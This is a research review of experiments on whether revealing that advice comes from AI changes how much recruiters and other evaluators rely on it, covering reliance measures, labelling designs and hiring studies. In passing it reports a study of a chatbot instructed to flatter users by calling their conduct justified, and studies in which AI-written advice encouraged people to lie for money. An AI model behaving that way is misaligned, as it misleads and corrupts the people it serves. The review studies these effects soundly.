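# Does making AI use visible change how much human evaluators rely on its recommendations?

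## Two meanings of visible AI use, and how reliance is measured

Many employers now give the people who screen job applicants a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a score, a ranking or a suggestion of whom to interview. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which more than 55% of human resources (HR) leaders in the United States used predictive algorithms to assist hiring. Where a person still makes the final choice, the software's contribution depends on how that person uses its advice. Researchers have run many experiments on this, including some that test whether it matters that the use of AI is visible.

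AI use can be visible in two senses. For example, a recruiter might choose which applicant in each pair to interview for a sales job, with a suggested choice shown on screen beside each pair. The recruiter may know that the suggestions come from an AI and not from, say, a senior colleague. The recruiter's manager may also be able to see how often the recruiter follows them.

These are separate questions, though people use the word "visible" for both. The recruiter is the *decision-maker*, who receives the recommendation and makes the final decision. The manager is an *observer*, who sees and judges the decision-maker's work. *Source visibility* is whether the decision-maker knows the recommendation comes from an AI. *Reliance visibility* is whether an observer can see how often the decision-maker follows the AI.

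Source visibility can change how accurate the recruiter thinks the advice is, or which sort of applicant they think it might misjudge. Reliance visibility changes what following the advice might reveal about the recruiter, without changing the quality of the advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) describes an HR committee whose members can see that one colleague almost always follows the hiring algorithm. If the algorithm is accurate, that colleague may be choosing very well, but the others may still suspect a lack of effort, skill or judgement.

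A firm can have either kind of visibility without the other. It can tell its recruiters about the AI but keep each recruiter's record private, or it can log how often recruiters accept "suggested" candidates without telling them where the suggestions come from. Most experiments vary one kind and hold the other constant, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other. In Almog's field experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, every worker knew that the advice came from an AI, and the groups differed in what an HR specialist could see. Other experiments vary the source, giving recruiters the same recommendation from either an AI or a human expert.

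### Answering before and after the advice

Most of these experiments use a three-step set-up that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The recruiter first picks applicant A without help, then sees a recommendation for applicant B, and finally chooses between them. Because the researcher has both answers, a switch from A to B shows the influence of the advice, except in the occasional case where a second look alone would have changed the recruiter's mind.

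Suppose instead that the recruiter sees the recommendation for B from the start and picks B. The advice may have persuaded the recruiter, or B may have been plainly the stronger applicant, whom the recruiter would have chosen anyway. The final choice is the same in both cases, so the researcher can count agreement but cannot tell how much of it is due to the AI's influence. Almog asked for an initial answer for this reason, and also because the study was about being watched and the two steps made it obvious to workers that someone could track their use of the AI.

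The two-step design, which collects an answer before and after the AI's advice, has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this design. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those four also included a two-step version.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out two limitations of the two-step design. Many real decisions include no independent human choice before the AI's recommendation appears, and people may stick to a first answer once they have given it. For example, a recruiter who has already chosen A may defend that choice. The level of reliance in a two-step experiment may therefore not carry over to an office where the ranking is on the screen from the start. Comparisons between groups in the experiment are safer because everyone has answered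 twice.

A manager who has only a log of final choices can measure how often a recruiter agrees with the AI, but not how much the recruiter relies on it. A recruiter who mostly thinks as the AI does will look like a heavy follower. A researcher who shows participants the advice at the start has the same problem.

### Measures of reliance and of accuracy

The simplest measure for choices between options is the *switch rate*, the share of decisions in which a person drops an initial answer for the AI's different one. There are two versions of it:

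- switch rate over all decisions = switches to the AI's answer / all decisions
- switch rate over disagreements = switches to the AI's answer / decisions in which the initial answer differed from the AI's

The same behaviour can produce very different switch rates, depending on whether the rate covers all rounds or only those where the AI disagreed with the person. An earlier version of *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports both rates for workers whose reliance stayed private. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of all rounds and in 64.0% of the rounds where it disagreed with them. The rates differ because the workers had already given the AI's answer in a little over half of the rounds.

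Researchers have not settled on which decisions to count when measuring reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) count only disagreements, because they consider reliance meaningless when the person and the AI already agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also use disagreements as the denominator. Almog's main measure is the share of all rounds, because that is the number the HR specialist saw. The choice matters most when a treatment also changes people's first answers. If watched recruiters read the files more carefully and so agree with the AI more often before seeing its advice, their switch rate over all decisions will fall even though they are as willing to follow the advice as before.

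For numerical judgements, such as a score out of 100, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A recruiter who first gives an applicant 50, sees an AI score of 80 and settles on 59 has moved 9 of a possible 30 points, which puts a weight of 0.3 on the AI's advice. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, explain that when the adviser is one randomly chosen person, averaging the two opinions is generally most accurate, a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. The best weight would be higher than 0.5 for an AI that is much better than the person it advises.

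The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can become very large when the two are close. Logg and colleagues set every value above 1 to 1 and every value below 0 to 0. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) allowed values from −5 to 5. Participants in that study marked their confidence on a slider, and someone who took the advice into account could end up more confident than the adviser.

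An average weight also doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moved about 30% of the way toward the advice, or from one in which three people in ten adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measured separately how often people moved at all (by at least 3.5% of the slider's width) and how far they moved when they did.

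These measures of reliance don't show whether the advice improved decisions. The *accuracy gain* does, and it is accuracy after seeing the advice minus accuracy before it. Workers in Almog's private group were right in 55.3% of rounds before the advice and 79.1% after it, a gain of 23.8 percentage points. The AI alone was right 85% of the time. Final decisions can therefore be worse than the AI's own even when the gain is large, so it helps to consider the gain and the final accuracy separately.

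*Selective reliance* is following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Measuring it takes the initial answer, the advice, the final answer and the truth. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the person can switch (good) or stay (bad). When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, staying is good and switching is bad. Two ratios follow:

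- relative AI reliance = the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches
- relative self-reliance = the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stays

Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements without knowing who is right will score about 0.6 on relative AI reliance and 0.4 on relative self-reliance, which add up to 1. In a choice between two options, a sum above 1 means selective reliance, and a sum below 1 means the person follows bad advice more readily than good.

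### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

*Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm aversion* is giving it less weight for the same reason. To show either one, a researcher has to keep the advice the same and change only where people think it came from. Logg and colleagues did this with 202 people who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds. The study found algorithm appreciation, since participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people.

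Writers often use "aversion" more loosely. An influential 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less likely to choose an algorithm over an inferior human forecaster after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human. Later authors nevertheless cited the paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

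Others use "algorithm aversion" more broadly, for any failure to make full use of good algorithmic advice. But the same low switch rate could have several causes. A recruiter who ignores an accurate ranking may dislike algorithms, or may just think too highly of their own judgement, since people discount advice from other people too. The recruiter may even think the algorithm is excellent but override it because the manager is watching.

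*Automation bias* is following automated advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis list it among the reasons people accept incorrect recommendations. The term doesn't cover every case of being misled. For example, a recruiter who follows an AI's recommendation of an applicant with a forged degree shows automation bias if the file contains a letter from the university denying the degree, but not if nothing in the file reveals the forgery.

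### When less reliance helps and when it hurts

Suppose the recruiter from the earlier example sees 100 pairs of applicants, with one right choice in each. Without help, the recruiter would get 60 right, while the AI gets 80 right. They disagree on 40 pairs, where the AI is right in 30 and the recruiter in 10. They agree on the other 60, where both are right in 50 and wrong in 10.

Now let the recruiter follow the AI in a share *f* of the disagreements, picked at random. The 50 pairs on which both are right stay right. Following the AI adds 30*f* correct choices, and staying put adds 10(1 − *f*). Altogether:

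correct choices = 50 + 30*f* + 10(1 − *f*) = 60 + 20*f*

If *f*, the recruiter's switch rate over disagreements, falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the recruiter makes 70 correct choices in a hundred instead of 72. The same change lowers the switch rate over all decisions by four percentage points.

That loss depends entirely on the assumption that the recruiter drops switches at random. Going from 0.6 to 0.5 means the recruiter makes four fewer switches, and the dropped ones could be any four.

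| How the recruiter treats the 40 disagreements | Right advice followed (of 30) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 24 at random | 18 | 6 | 72 |
| Follows 20 at random | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| Starts from the 24, then drops four that were right | 14 | 6 | 68 |
| Starts from the 24, then drops four that were wrong | 18 | 2 | 76 |
| Follows all 40 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
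| Follows only the 30 that are right | 30 | 0 | 90 |

Three of these rows have the same switch rate, 50% of disagreements, but their accuracy ranges from 68 to 76. The recruiter loses one correct choice for each piece of right advice dropped and gains one for each piece of wrong advice dropped, so lower reliance helps when more than half of the dropped advice was wrong. Dropping advice at random lowers accuracy, because only a quarter of the AI's recommendations in the disagreements are wrong. Even a recruiter who dropped all of the wrong advice and none of the right advice would reach only 90, because the recruiter and the AI are both wrong on ten pairs.

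The same gap between how much people rely on advice and how well they do so appears when they see the advice from the start. In an example from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, an AI is right in seven of ten decisions with two options, and a person follows its advice in seven. The person could get anywhere from four to ten decisions right, depending on which advice they follow. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad would average 5.8.

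Guo and colleagues offer a way to split the loss into two parts. Suppose the applicants' files held enough information to separate good advice from bad perfectly. An ideal recruiter would then follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and get 90 right. The recruiter who follows 24 at random gets 72, which is 18 fewer. If those 24 had all been good recommendations, the score would have been 84, so 6 of the missing points come from following the AI too seldom and the other 12 from following it in the wrong cases. Real files are seldom so informative. If they gave no clue about which recommendations to trust, the best policy would be to follow all 40, for a score of 80, and any override would lower the score on average.

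"Over-reliance" has different meanings for the same reason. *Adjust for Trust* uses it for the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people switch to, which is six out of ten for this recruiter. Guo and colleagues use it to mean following the AI more often overall than an ideal decision-maker would. By that definition, this recruiter under-relies, following the AI 60% of the time when the ideal is 75%.

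## Experiments that reveal or withhold the AI source of advice

In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, some people saw advice under an AI label and others saw identical advice under a human label. This design, called a *label swap*, shows whether people treat an AI's advice differently from a person's. An employer deciding whether to tell its recruiters that an AI ranks the applicants needs a comparison between an AI label and no label, because no human made the ranking.

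To study that choice, a researcher needs an *unlabelled condition*, a group that gets the advice without learning who or what produced it. Experiments on source visibility use four kinds of comparison, often more than one at a time:

| Design | What differs between groups | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap | Same advice, with an AI label or a human label | Whether people treat an AI's advice differently from a human's |
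| Labelled against unlabelled | Same advice, with an AI label or no label | What telling people about the AI does |
| Deliberate mislabelling | Same advice, with a true label or a false one | Whether people respond to the label or to the way the advice reads |
| No-advice control | Advice or no advice | Whether the advice has any influence at all |

Mislabelling the source of advice is useful because AI advice often reads differently from human advice. If every label is true and people prefer the human advice, they may be reacting to the label or to the writing.

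Comparing evaluators who receive AI advice with those who receive none doesn't by itself show the effect of labeling the advice as AI-generated. In a hiring experiment in *Better Together* (2025), every candidate completed an interview with an AI, but only some of the recruiters saw the resulting report. Comparing the two groups of recruiters shows what difference the report makes, but not whether it matters that recruiters know an AI produced it.

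### Why a label swap does not measure disclosure

The difference that a label swap finds has two parts:

AI label − human label = (AI label − no label) − (human label − no label)

An experiment that only compares reliance on the same advice labeled as AI or as human cannot separate the effect of disclosing AI use from the effect of telling people that a human gave the advice. Measuring the effect of disclosure requires comparing the AI label with no label. The rest of the difference between the AI and human labels comes from the human label.

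A gap between ratings of work labelled human and work labelled AI doesn't show which label caused it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. All participants rated comments from the same pool, but one group read that a human had written them, another that an AI had, and a third read nothing about the author. Two more groups read that a human and an AI had worked together. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label, so the gap between the first two came from the human label raising scores.

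Compared with no label, the human label raised ratings of bad arguments by 0.95 points and the AI label raised them by 0.13. Comparing only the two labels would have shown a gap of 0.82 points, and a reader might have concluded that disclosing AI authorship makes people more critical. All the groups rated sound arguments about equally, so people who saw the human label were worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

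These participants were judging labelled work, not receiving labelled advice about it. They were more like a recruiter reading a cover letter marked as written by AI than one reading an AI's opinion of the applicant.

In a field experiment reported in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) emailed 4,534 students on a US university's job platform a recommendation for a short-term job. The email attributed the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, attributed it to the employer, or named no source. Across all three groups, 8.2% of students clicked through to the job. Compared with naming no source, naming the algorithm lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 28% of the average rate. Naming the employer changed it by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the AI and human labels therefore came almost entirely from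 disclosing the algorithm.

This is good evidence that disclosure can change what people do. But the students were applicants, not evaluators, and they had a reason to react that a recruiter doesn't have. An algorithm can send the same invitation to thousands of people, so a student who learns that an algorithm picked them may expect more competition for the job.

Bana and Boudreau could not fully separate this reasoning from a dislike of algorithms. The fall was 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 1.5 points among STEM students. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of aversion among people who know less about the technology, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, which appears to be a later account of the same experiment, emphasizes expectations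 more. It reports that disclosure lowered participation by about a quarter among 4,562 job seekers. Responses were consistent with beliefs about match quality, the information used and the amount of competition, and this pattern was strongest among people with STEM backgrounds.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

People who see no label still form ideas about the source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A language model had written all the messages. Some readers saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't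 sure.

Such guesses affect how large the effect of disclosure can be. Suppose recruiters follow 50% of suggestions labelled AI and 60% of the same suggestions labelled human. Suppose also that in the unlabelled group, four recruiters in ten assume the source is an AI, six assume it is a human, and all of them act as if someone had told them so. The unlabelled group will then follow 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56% of the suggestions. Disclosing the AI lowers this to 50%, a fall of 6 points, while the label swap shows a gap of 10. If *p* is the share of people who already assume an AI, then:

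effect of disclosure = (1 − *p*) × (AI label − human label)

Disclosing that advice comes from an AI changes nothing if everyone already assumes it does, however much people dislike AI advice. If everyone assumes the advice comes from a human, disclosure has the same effect as switching its label from "human" to "AI".

In the job-seeker experiment, students seem to have assumed a human source when none was named. They clicked equally often whether the email named the employer or no one, and Bana and Boudreau suggest that they took an unattributed recommendation to be the employer's. In the experiment on faulty arguments, unlabelled comments scored about the same as those labelled AI. This could mean either that many readers in 2026 assume an AI wrote an anonymous comment, or that an explicit statement of human authorship reassures people whatever they would have guessed.

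This also makes it hard to generalize results from one workplace to another. A recruiter who sees a score in a software window probably already suspects an algorithm, while one who gets a shortlist by email may assume a colleague made it. The second recruiter would learn much more from the same disclosure.

Researchers withhold the source in different ways, which affects what people guess it is. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, one group rated texts without any mention of humans or AI during the study. Another group knew the different ways the texts might have been produced but not which one applied to each text. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) told people there was a 50% chance that a person had written their advice and a 50% chance that an algorithm had, because they thought people who were told nothing would assume a human had written it. Stating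 the odds controls what people believe, but it also makes everyone think about AI. By the formula above, an experiment with *p* at one half can find only half of the gap that a label swap would find.

The wording of advice can also reveal its source, but it didn't in an experiment by Leib and colleagues. They offered people money for correctly guessing whether a human or an AI had written the advice they received, and 401 of 803 guessed correctly, no better than chance. The source of other texts is easier to identify, as an experiment on financial advice shows.

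### Advice under true labels, false labels and no labels

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the writing style and the source label separately. They prepared three versions of the advice for each of eight personal money decisions, such as whether to pay off a debt. ChatGPT wrote one in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant. The researchers then wrote one in the style of a certified financial planner and another in the style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same.

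Each of 285 US adults read advice on four of the decisions. One group saw true labels, one saw false labels and one saw none. Participants then rated the advice on ten seven-point scales, including whether they would trust it and feel comfortable following it.

Even without labels, people rated the planner-style advice above the AI-style advice on eight of the ten scales. They were responding to the writing, though some may also have recognised the source from it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a fuller report of the same experiment, annotators who weren't told which style was which identified the style correctly in 91.7% of judgements.

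Correctly labeling the AI-style advice as AI reliably changed ratings on only one scale, raising the score for how well the advice fitted the situation by 0.33 points. Falsely labeling the same advice as human raised the score for fit by 0.35 points and the score for overall quality by 0.40. Neither label reliably changed how willing people said they were to follow the advice.

The evidence is thin for Kapadia and colleagues' conclusion that inaccurate labels matter more than accurate ones. The false label raised ratings of overall quality by only 0.10 points more than the true label did, and the true label's own effect of 0.30 points was not statistically significant. Comparing each of the two labels with no label on ten scales takes 20 tests, so about one significant result would be expected by chance even if labels had no effect. The experiment provides stronger evidence that writing style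 matters, because ratings of planner-style and AI-style advice differed on most of the scales.

### What else people learn from a label

A label that names an AI may also suggest how good the advice is. Gallegos and colleagues labeled the author an *expert* AI model. Leib and colleagues explained that their algorithm had trained on more than 500 million pages of text and then on advice from other participants. Each comparison shows the effect of its particular description, and the label "AI" alone might have a different effect.

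Suppose a recruiter follows suggestions less often after learning that they come from an AI. The recruiter may dislike taking advice from a machine, or may have assumed the suggestions came from an experienced colleague and now think they are less accurate. The second reaction is sensible if the AI really is less accurate than the colleague would have been. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by giving every group the same track record for the adviser. But this shows how people react to an AI when they know its accuracy, and many recruiters don't know how accurate their software is.

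The choice of human adviser matters just as much in a label swap, because people may think well of an AI compared with a stranger but poorly of it compared with a specialist. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, the human adviser was another participant with no special knowledge. In the policy experiment it was an expert, and on the job platform it was the employer, who had a say in the hiring.

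The financial-advice experiment in *Trustworthy FinAInce* included both sorts of human label, planner and forum. The planner label raised ratings of how knowledgeable the source seemed by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label. The forum label raised them by 0.09 and the AI label by 0.05, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI's rating was therefore 0.18 standard deviations below the planner's, which might be interpreted as algorithm aversion if that were the only comparison. It was only 0.04 below the forum's.

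### False labels, and true labels that people doubt

When a study shows the same text under different source labels, at least one of the labels is usually false. Nahar and colleagues told participants afterwards that humans with AI assistance had written all the comments, so only one of their four labels was true. Gallegos and colleagues also revealed at the end that an AI had written every message, including those labelled as the work of a policy expert. An ethics board may accept this deception in a short online study, but deceiving working recruiters about advice that affects real applicants is harder to justify. Comparing an AI label with no label requires no false statement, as long as an AI did produce the advice.

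Some researchers have varied the stated source of advice without deceiving participants. On the job platform, employers chose keywords and software matched those keywords to students' LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could truthfully attribute a recommendation to either the employer or an algorithm. Leib and colleagues collected advice from people and an AI, put all of it through the same quality checks, and drew 20 texts at random for each combination of author and type of advice. Participants who were told the source of their advice were told the true source.

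People don't always believe a truthful label of who is advising them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT or another participant, and told them truthfully which it was. Everyone who chatted with the AI believed the label, but only 64% of those who chatted with a human did. The gap was smaller in the earlier policy experiment, where 94.6% believed the AI label and 89.3% believed the human one.

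If a third of the people who are told that advice comes from a human think it comes from an AI, comparing the two labels will tend to understate how differently people treat human and AI advice. Researchers can repeat the analysis with only those who believed the label. Maier and colleagues did this and got almost the same results. But people who believe a label may differ from those who don't, so the groups are no longer strictly random. Doubt about human labels doesn't affect a comparison between an AI label and no label.

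### Rating advice and acting on it

In the live-chat experiment, participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the researchers carried out the winner's choice. Participants rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing, both large differences. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI and £28.30 after talking to a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire alone would have shown a strong preference for AI without showing that donations were similar.

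A third group got no advice and gave £30.40, which was not significantly different from either of the others. If neither adviser had much influence on donations, people's opinion of the adviser had little influence to strengthen or weaken, so the result is less informative about the source of advice than it first appears. The conversations also differed in content, with the AI writing about 525 words in each and the humans about 65, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a label.

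An experiment that varied only the label also found that warnings changed people's opinions of a chatbot but not its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, in some cases with a further line about the harm this can do. A control group saw no banner.

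The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome, including opinions of the chatbot. The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. But they did not reliably change people's belief that they had been in the right or their intention to repair the relationship. The estimates do not rule out a small reduction in that belief, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

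The warnings about flattery changed opinions, but disclosing the use of AI did not. Many participants had probably realised that they were talking to a chatbot, in which case they learned nothing new from the plain banner. The study also measured influence by what people said about themselves and their intentions, and did not check whether they later apologised.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes a questionnaire study in which revealing AI authorship lowered people's ratings of the source's competence but didn't change their intention to use the advice.

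Leib and colleagues measured behaviour by asking 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number, with pay rising from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Nobody could check the reports, so people could lie for money. Before reporting, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Either a human or an AI had written it, and participants knew either which one had or only that each was equally likely. A control group got no advice.

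Honest reports would average 3.5, but people without advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. Advice to be honest made no difference, with an average of 4.00 when it came from the AI and people didn't know the source, so it can't be used to test whether disclosure weakens influence. The AI's advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when people didn't know the source and 4.61 when they knew it came from an AI. When people knew the source, AI and human advice had much the same effect.

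The averages were nearly identical, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the effect of disclosure running from −0.24 to +0.29. Since the advice raised reports by 0.61, disclosure could have removed as much as two fifths of its effect without the experiment detecting it. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier study by the same team, somewhat strengthens the evidence that disclosure makes little difference. It used an older language model and a game in which two players earned money only if they reported the same number. Advice to lie raised the average report from 4.22 to 4.99, and disclosure again made no detectable difference among the 1,572 participants.

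People in these games had a selfish reason to accept the advice, and an excuse to lie may work equally well whether it comes from a person or an AI. But a recruiter who wants to pick the better applicant has more reason to care whether the adviser is good.

The experiment with policy messages gives a more precise estimate, though of attitudes rather than behaviour. The messages moved readers' support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to +1.96. The interval excludes a loss of more than about a fifth of the messages' effect.

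### How much direct evidence there is

Seven of these experiments compare an AI label with a withheld source:

| Experiment | Task | What the researchers measured | AI label compared with source withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues, 2021 | Reporting die rolls in pairs | Behaviour | No detectable difference |
| Leib and colleagues, 2023 | Reporting die rolls alone | Behaviour | 4.61 against 4.59 after advice to lie |
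| Bana and Boudreau | Responding to a recommended job | Behaviour (clicks) | 2.3 points lower |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Reading a policy message | Change in stated support | 0.11 points higher, not significant |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Assessing financial advice | Ratings and intentions | Higher on one scale of ten |
| Nahar and colleagues | Judging arguments | Ratings of logic | 2.53 against 2.40 for faulty arguments |
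| Ibrahim and colleagues | Discussing a personal conflict | Ratings and intentions | No detectable difference |

Only three of the seven studies measured behaviour, and the only one that found a clear change involved job seekers with their own reason to avoid an algorithm. The others suggest that disclosure alone usually has little effect. This is only a reasonable starting guess for hiring, because none of the seven gave people a recommendation and asked them to choose between candidates. None reports a switch rate or a weight of advice either, so we can't tell from them whether disclosure makes people more selective about which advice they follow.

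The better-known hiring experiments don't test whether evaluators rely on AI advice differently when its source is disclosed than when it is withheld. One experiment with French recruiters compared an algorithm's recommendation with a human expert's and with no recommendation, but no group received a recommendation from an unnamed source. Meta-analyses of AI against human advice likewise address the effect of labeling advice as AI rather than human, not the effect of disclosing an AI source.

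In a fairly simple direct test, recruiters would choose between applicants, see an AI's suggestions, and choose again. The researcher would tell half of them that the suggestions came from an AI and tell the other half nothing about the source. At the end, the researcher would ask the uninformed half where they thought the suggestions came from, because finding no difference between the groups would mean little if most of that half had guessed it was an AI.

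## Recruiters given a recommendation from an AI or from a human expert

Most hiring experiments on the source of advice compare an AI adviser with a human one. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, made this comparison with 694 French professionals who screen job applications, asking them to choose between two applicants for an HR manager post. About half of the professionals had at least three years' experience selecting staff, and 63% had never used software that recommends candidates.

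One applicant's résumé matched the job description exactly, while the other applicant fell short on experience, education, languages and management skills. One group of recruiters read both résumés and decided without advice. The other four groups also saw a recommendation, which came from either an expert or an algorithm and favoured either the suitable applicant (good advice) or the unsuitable one (bad advice). Recruiters then chose the applicant they thought was better, scored each out of ten, and rated their trust in the recommendation on a nine-point scale.

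No recruiter gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment has no switch rate. It can still measure the advice's influence, because recruiters were randomly assigned to get advice or none.

### More trust in the expert, worse choices with the algorithm

Recruiters trusted the expert's recommendation more than the algorithm's, by 0.44 points on the nine-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. But among those who received bad advice, more put the unsuitable applicant first when the advice came from the algorithm (55.4%) than when it came from the expert (40%). With no advice, 35.8% did.

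Across good and bad advice, 67.0% of recruiters advised by an expert put the suitable applicant first, compared with 56.1% of those advised by an algorithm and 64.2% of those given no advice. The difference between the expert and algorithm groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but neither group differed reliably from the group given no advice.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux concluded that recruiters say they trust human experts more than algorithms, but that algorithms influence them more. The claim about influence needs checking, because recruiters can make worse choices with an algorithm without relying on it more.

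### Whether the algorithm had more influence

If recruiters gave the algorithm's advice more weight, its good advice should have helped more than the expert's, just as its bad advice did more harm. The overall figures and those for bad advice together imply roughly these percentages:

| Adviser | Suitable applicant first after good advice | Suitable applicant first after bad advice | Recommended applicant first, all advice |
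|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 74% | 60% | 57% |
| Algorithm | 68% | 45% | 62% |

Recruiters agreed with the algorithm 62% of the time and with the expert 57%. With 557 recruiters across the four groups, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The clearer difference is in which recommendations recruiters agreed with. Compared with no advice, good advice from the algorithm raised the suitable applicant's share by about 4 points, and bad advice lowered it by about 20. Good advice from the expert raised it by about 10 points, and bad advice lowered it by about 4. A general preference for algorithms would not produce this pattern, since the algorithm's good advice raised the share by less, if anything, than the expert's.

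Without advice, recruiters scored the suitable applicant an average of 0.54 points higher than the unsuitable one. After bad advice from the algorithm, they scored the unsuitable applicant 0.20 points higher. Of the four groups given advice, only this one differed detectably from the group without it. Moving from good advice to bad changed the gap between the applicants by 0.83 points when the advice came from the algorithm and by 0.44 points when it came from the expert.

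The difference between those two changes, called the interaction of source and advice quality, is the direct test of whether the algorithm had more influence than the expert. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux estimated it at 0.38 points with a standard error of 0.234, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the algorithm might have had much more influence than the expert or no more at all. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that recruiters made worse choices after bad advice from this algorithm than after bad advice from this expert.

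Even that rests on a single pair of résumés, which every recruiter saw once. Something about that pair could have made the algorithm's bad recommendation plausible, and adding more recruiters would not solve that problem. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that people may have thought the adviser had noticed a cue they had missed.

They also do not attribute the bad choices to automation bias alone, because more than a third of recruiters chose the unsuitable applicant without any advice. With the algorithm's bad advice, 55% did, so by this comparison the advice accounts for about 20 percentage points. The recruiters gave no answer before seeing the advice, so it is impossible to tell which of them it swayed.

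### What differed besides the label

The human expert was the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used several times before. Recruiters read excerpts from phone conversations with this person. The algorithm came from a fictional start-up called HR Predict and ranked applicants by how closely they matched the job description. The two sources therefore differed in reputation and in the form of their advice, as well as in whether they were human or AI.

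Each of these differences could explain part of the result. Recruiters may have trusted the agency head because the company had used the agency repeatedly, and an unknown consultant might have earned no more trust than the start-up did. A matching rate may also seem more exact than remarks on the phone, and so be harder to dispute. To separate the effect of the label from that of the format, a researcher would have to give some recruiters a matching rate calculated by a person. The experiment also had no unlabelled condition, so it can't show the effect of disclosing an AI source.

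### How wide the gap between trust and behaviour is

Each recruiter in the experiment had only one adviser, so the result that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call paradoxical comes from comparing different groups of people. Recruiters advised by the expert reported somewhat higher trust, while those advised by the algorithm made more bad choices.

Recruiters' trust in the algorithm wasn't low, averaging about 6.6 out of nine after good advice and 6.5 after bad advice, compared with 7.1 and 6.9 for the human expert. Trust was almost as high after bad advice as after good, so many recruiters probably didn't recognise the bad advice as bad. Those who followed the algorithm's advice were acting consistently with the trust they reported.

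The recruiters' trust ratings don't predict which adviser's mistakes will do more damage. Recruiters reported slightly more trust in the expert, but the larger problem was that they accepted the algorithm's bad recommendation. An employer that surveyed them might have worried instead that they were ignoring the algorithm.

Experience didn't clearly make recruiters less likely to follow bad recommendations. Those who had used such software trusted the algorithm 0.27 points less than those who hadn't. But in an exploratory analysis, recruiters with more experience selecting applicants seemed, if anything, more likely to choose the unsuitable applicant when the algorithm recommended them (p = 0.053). Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that expertise in traditional recruitment may not carry over to judging the output of opaque software.

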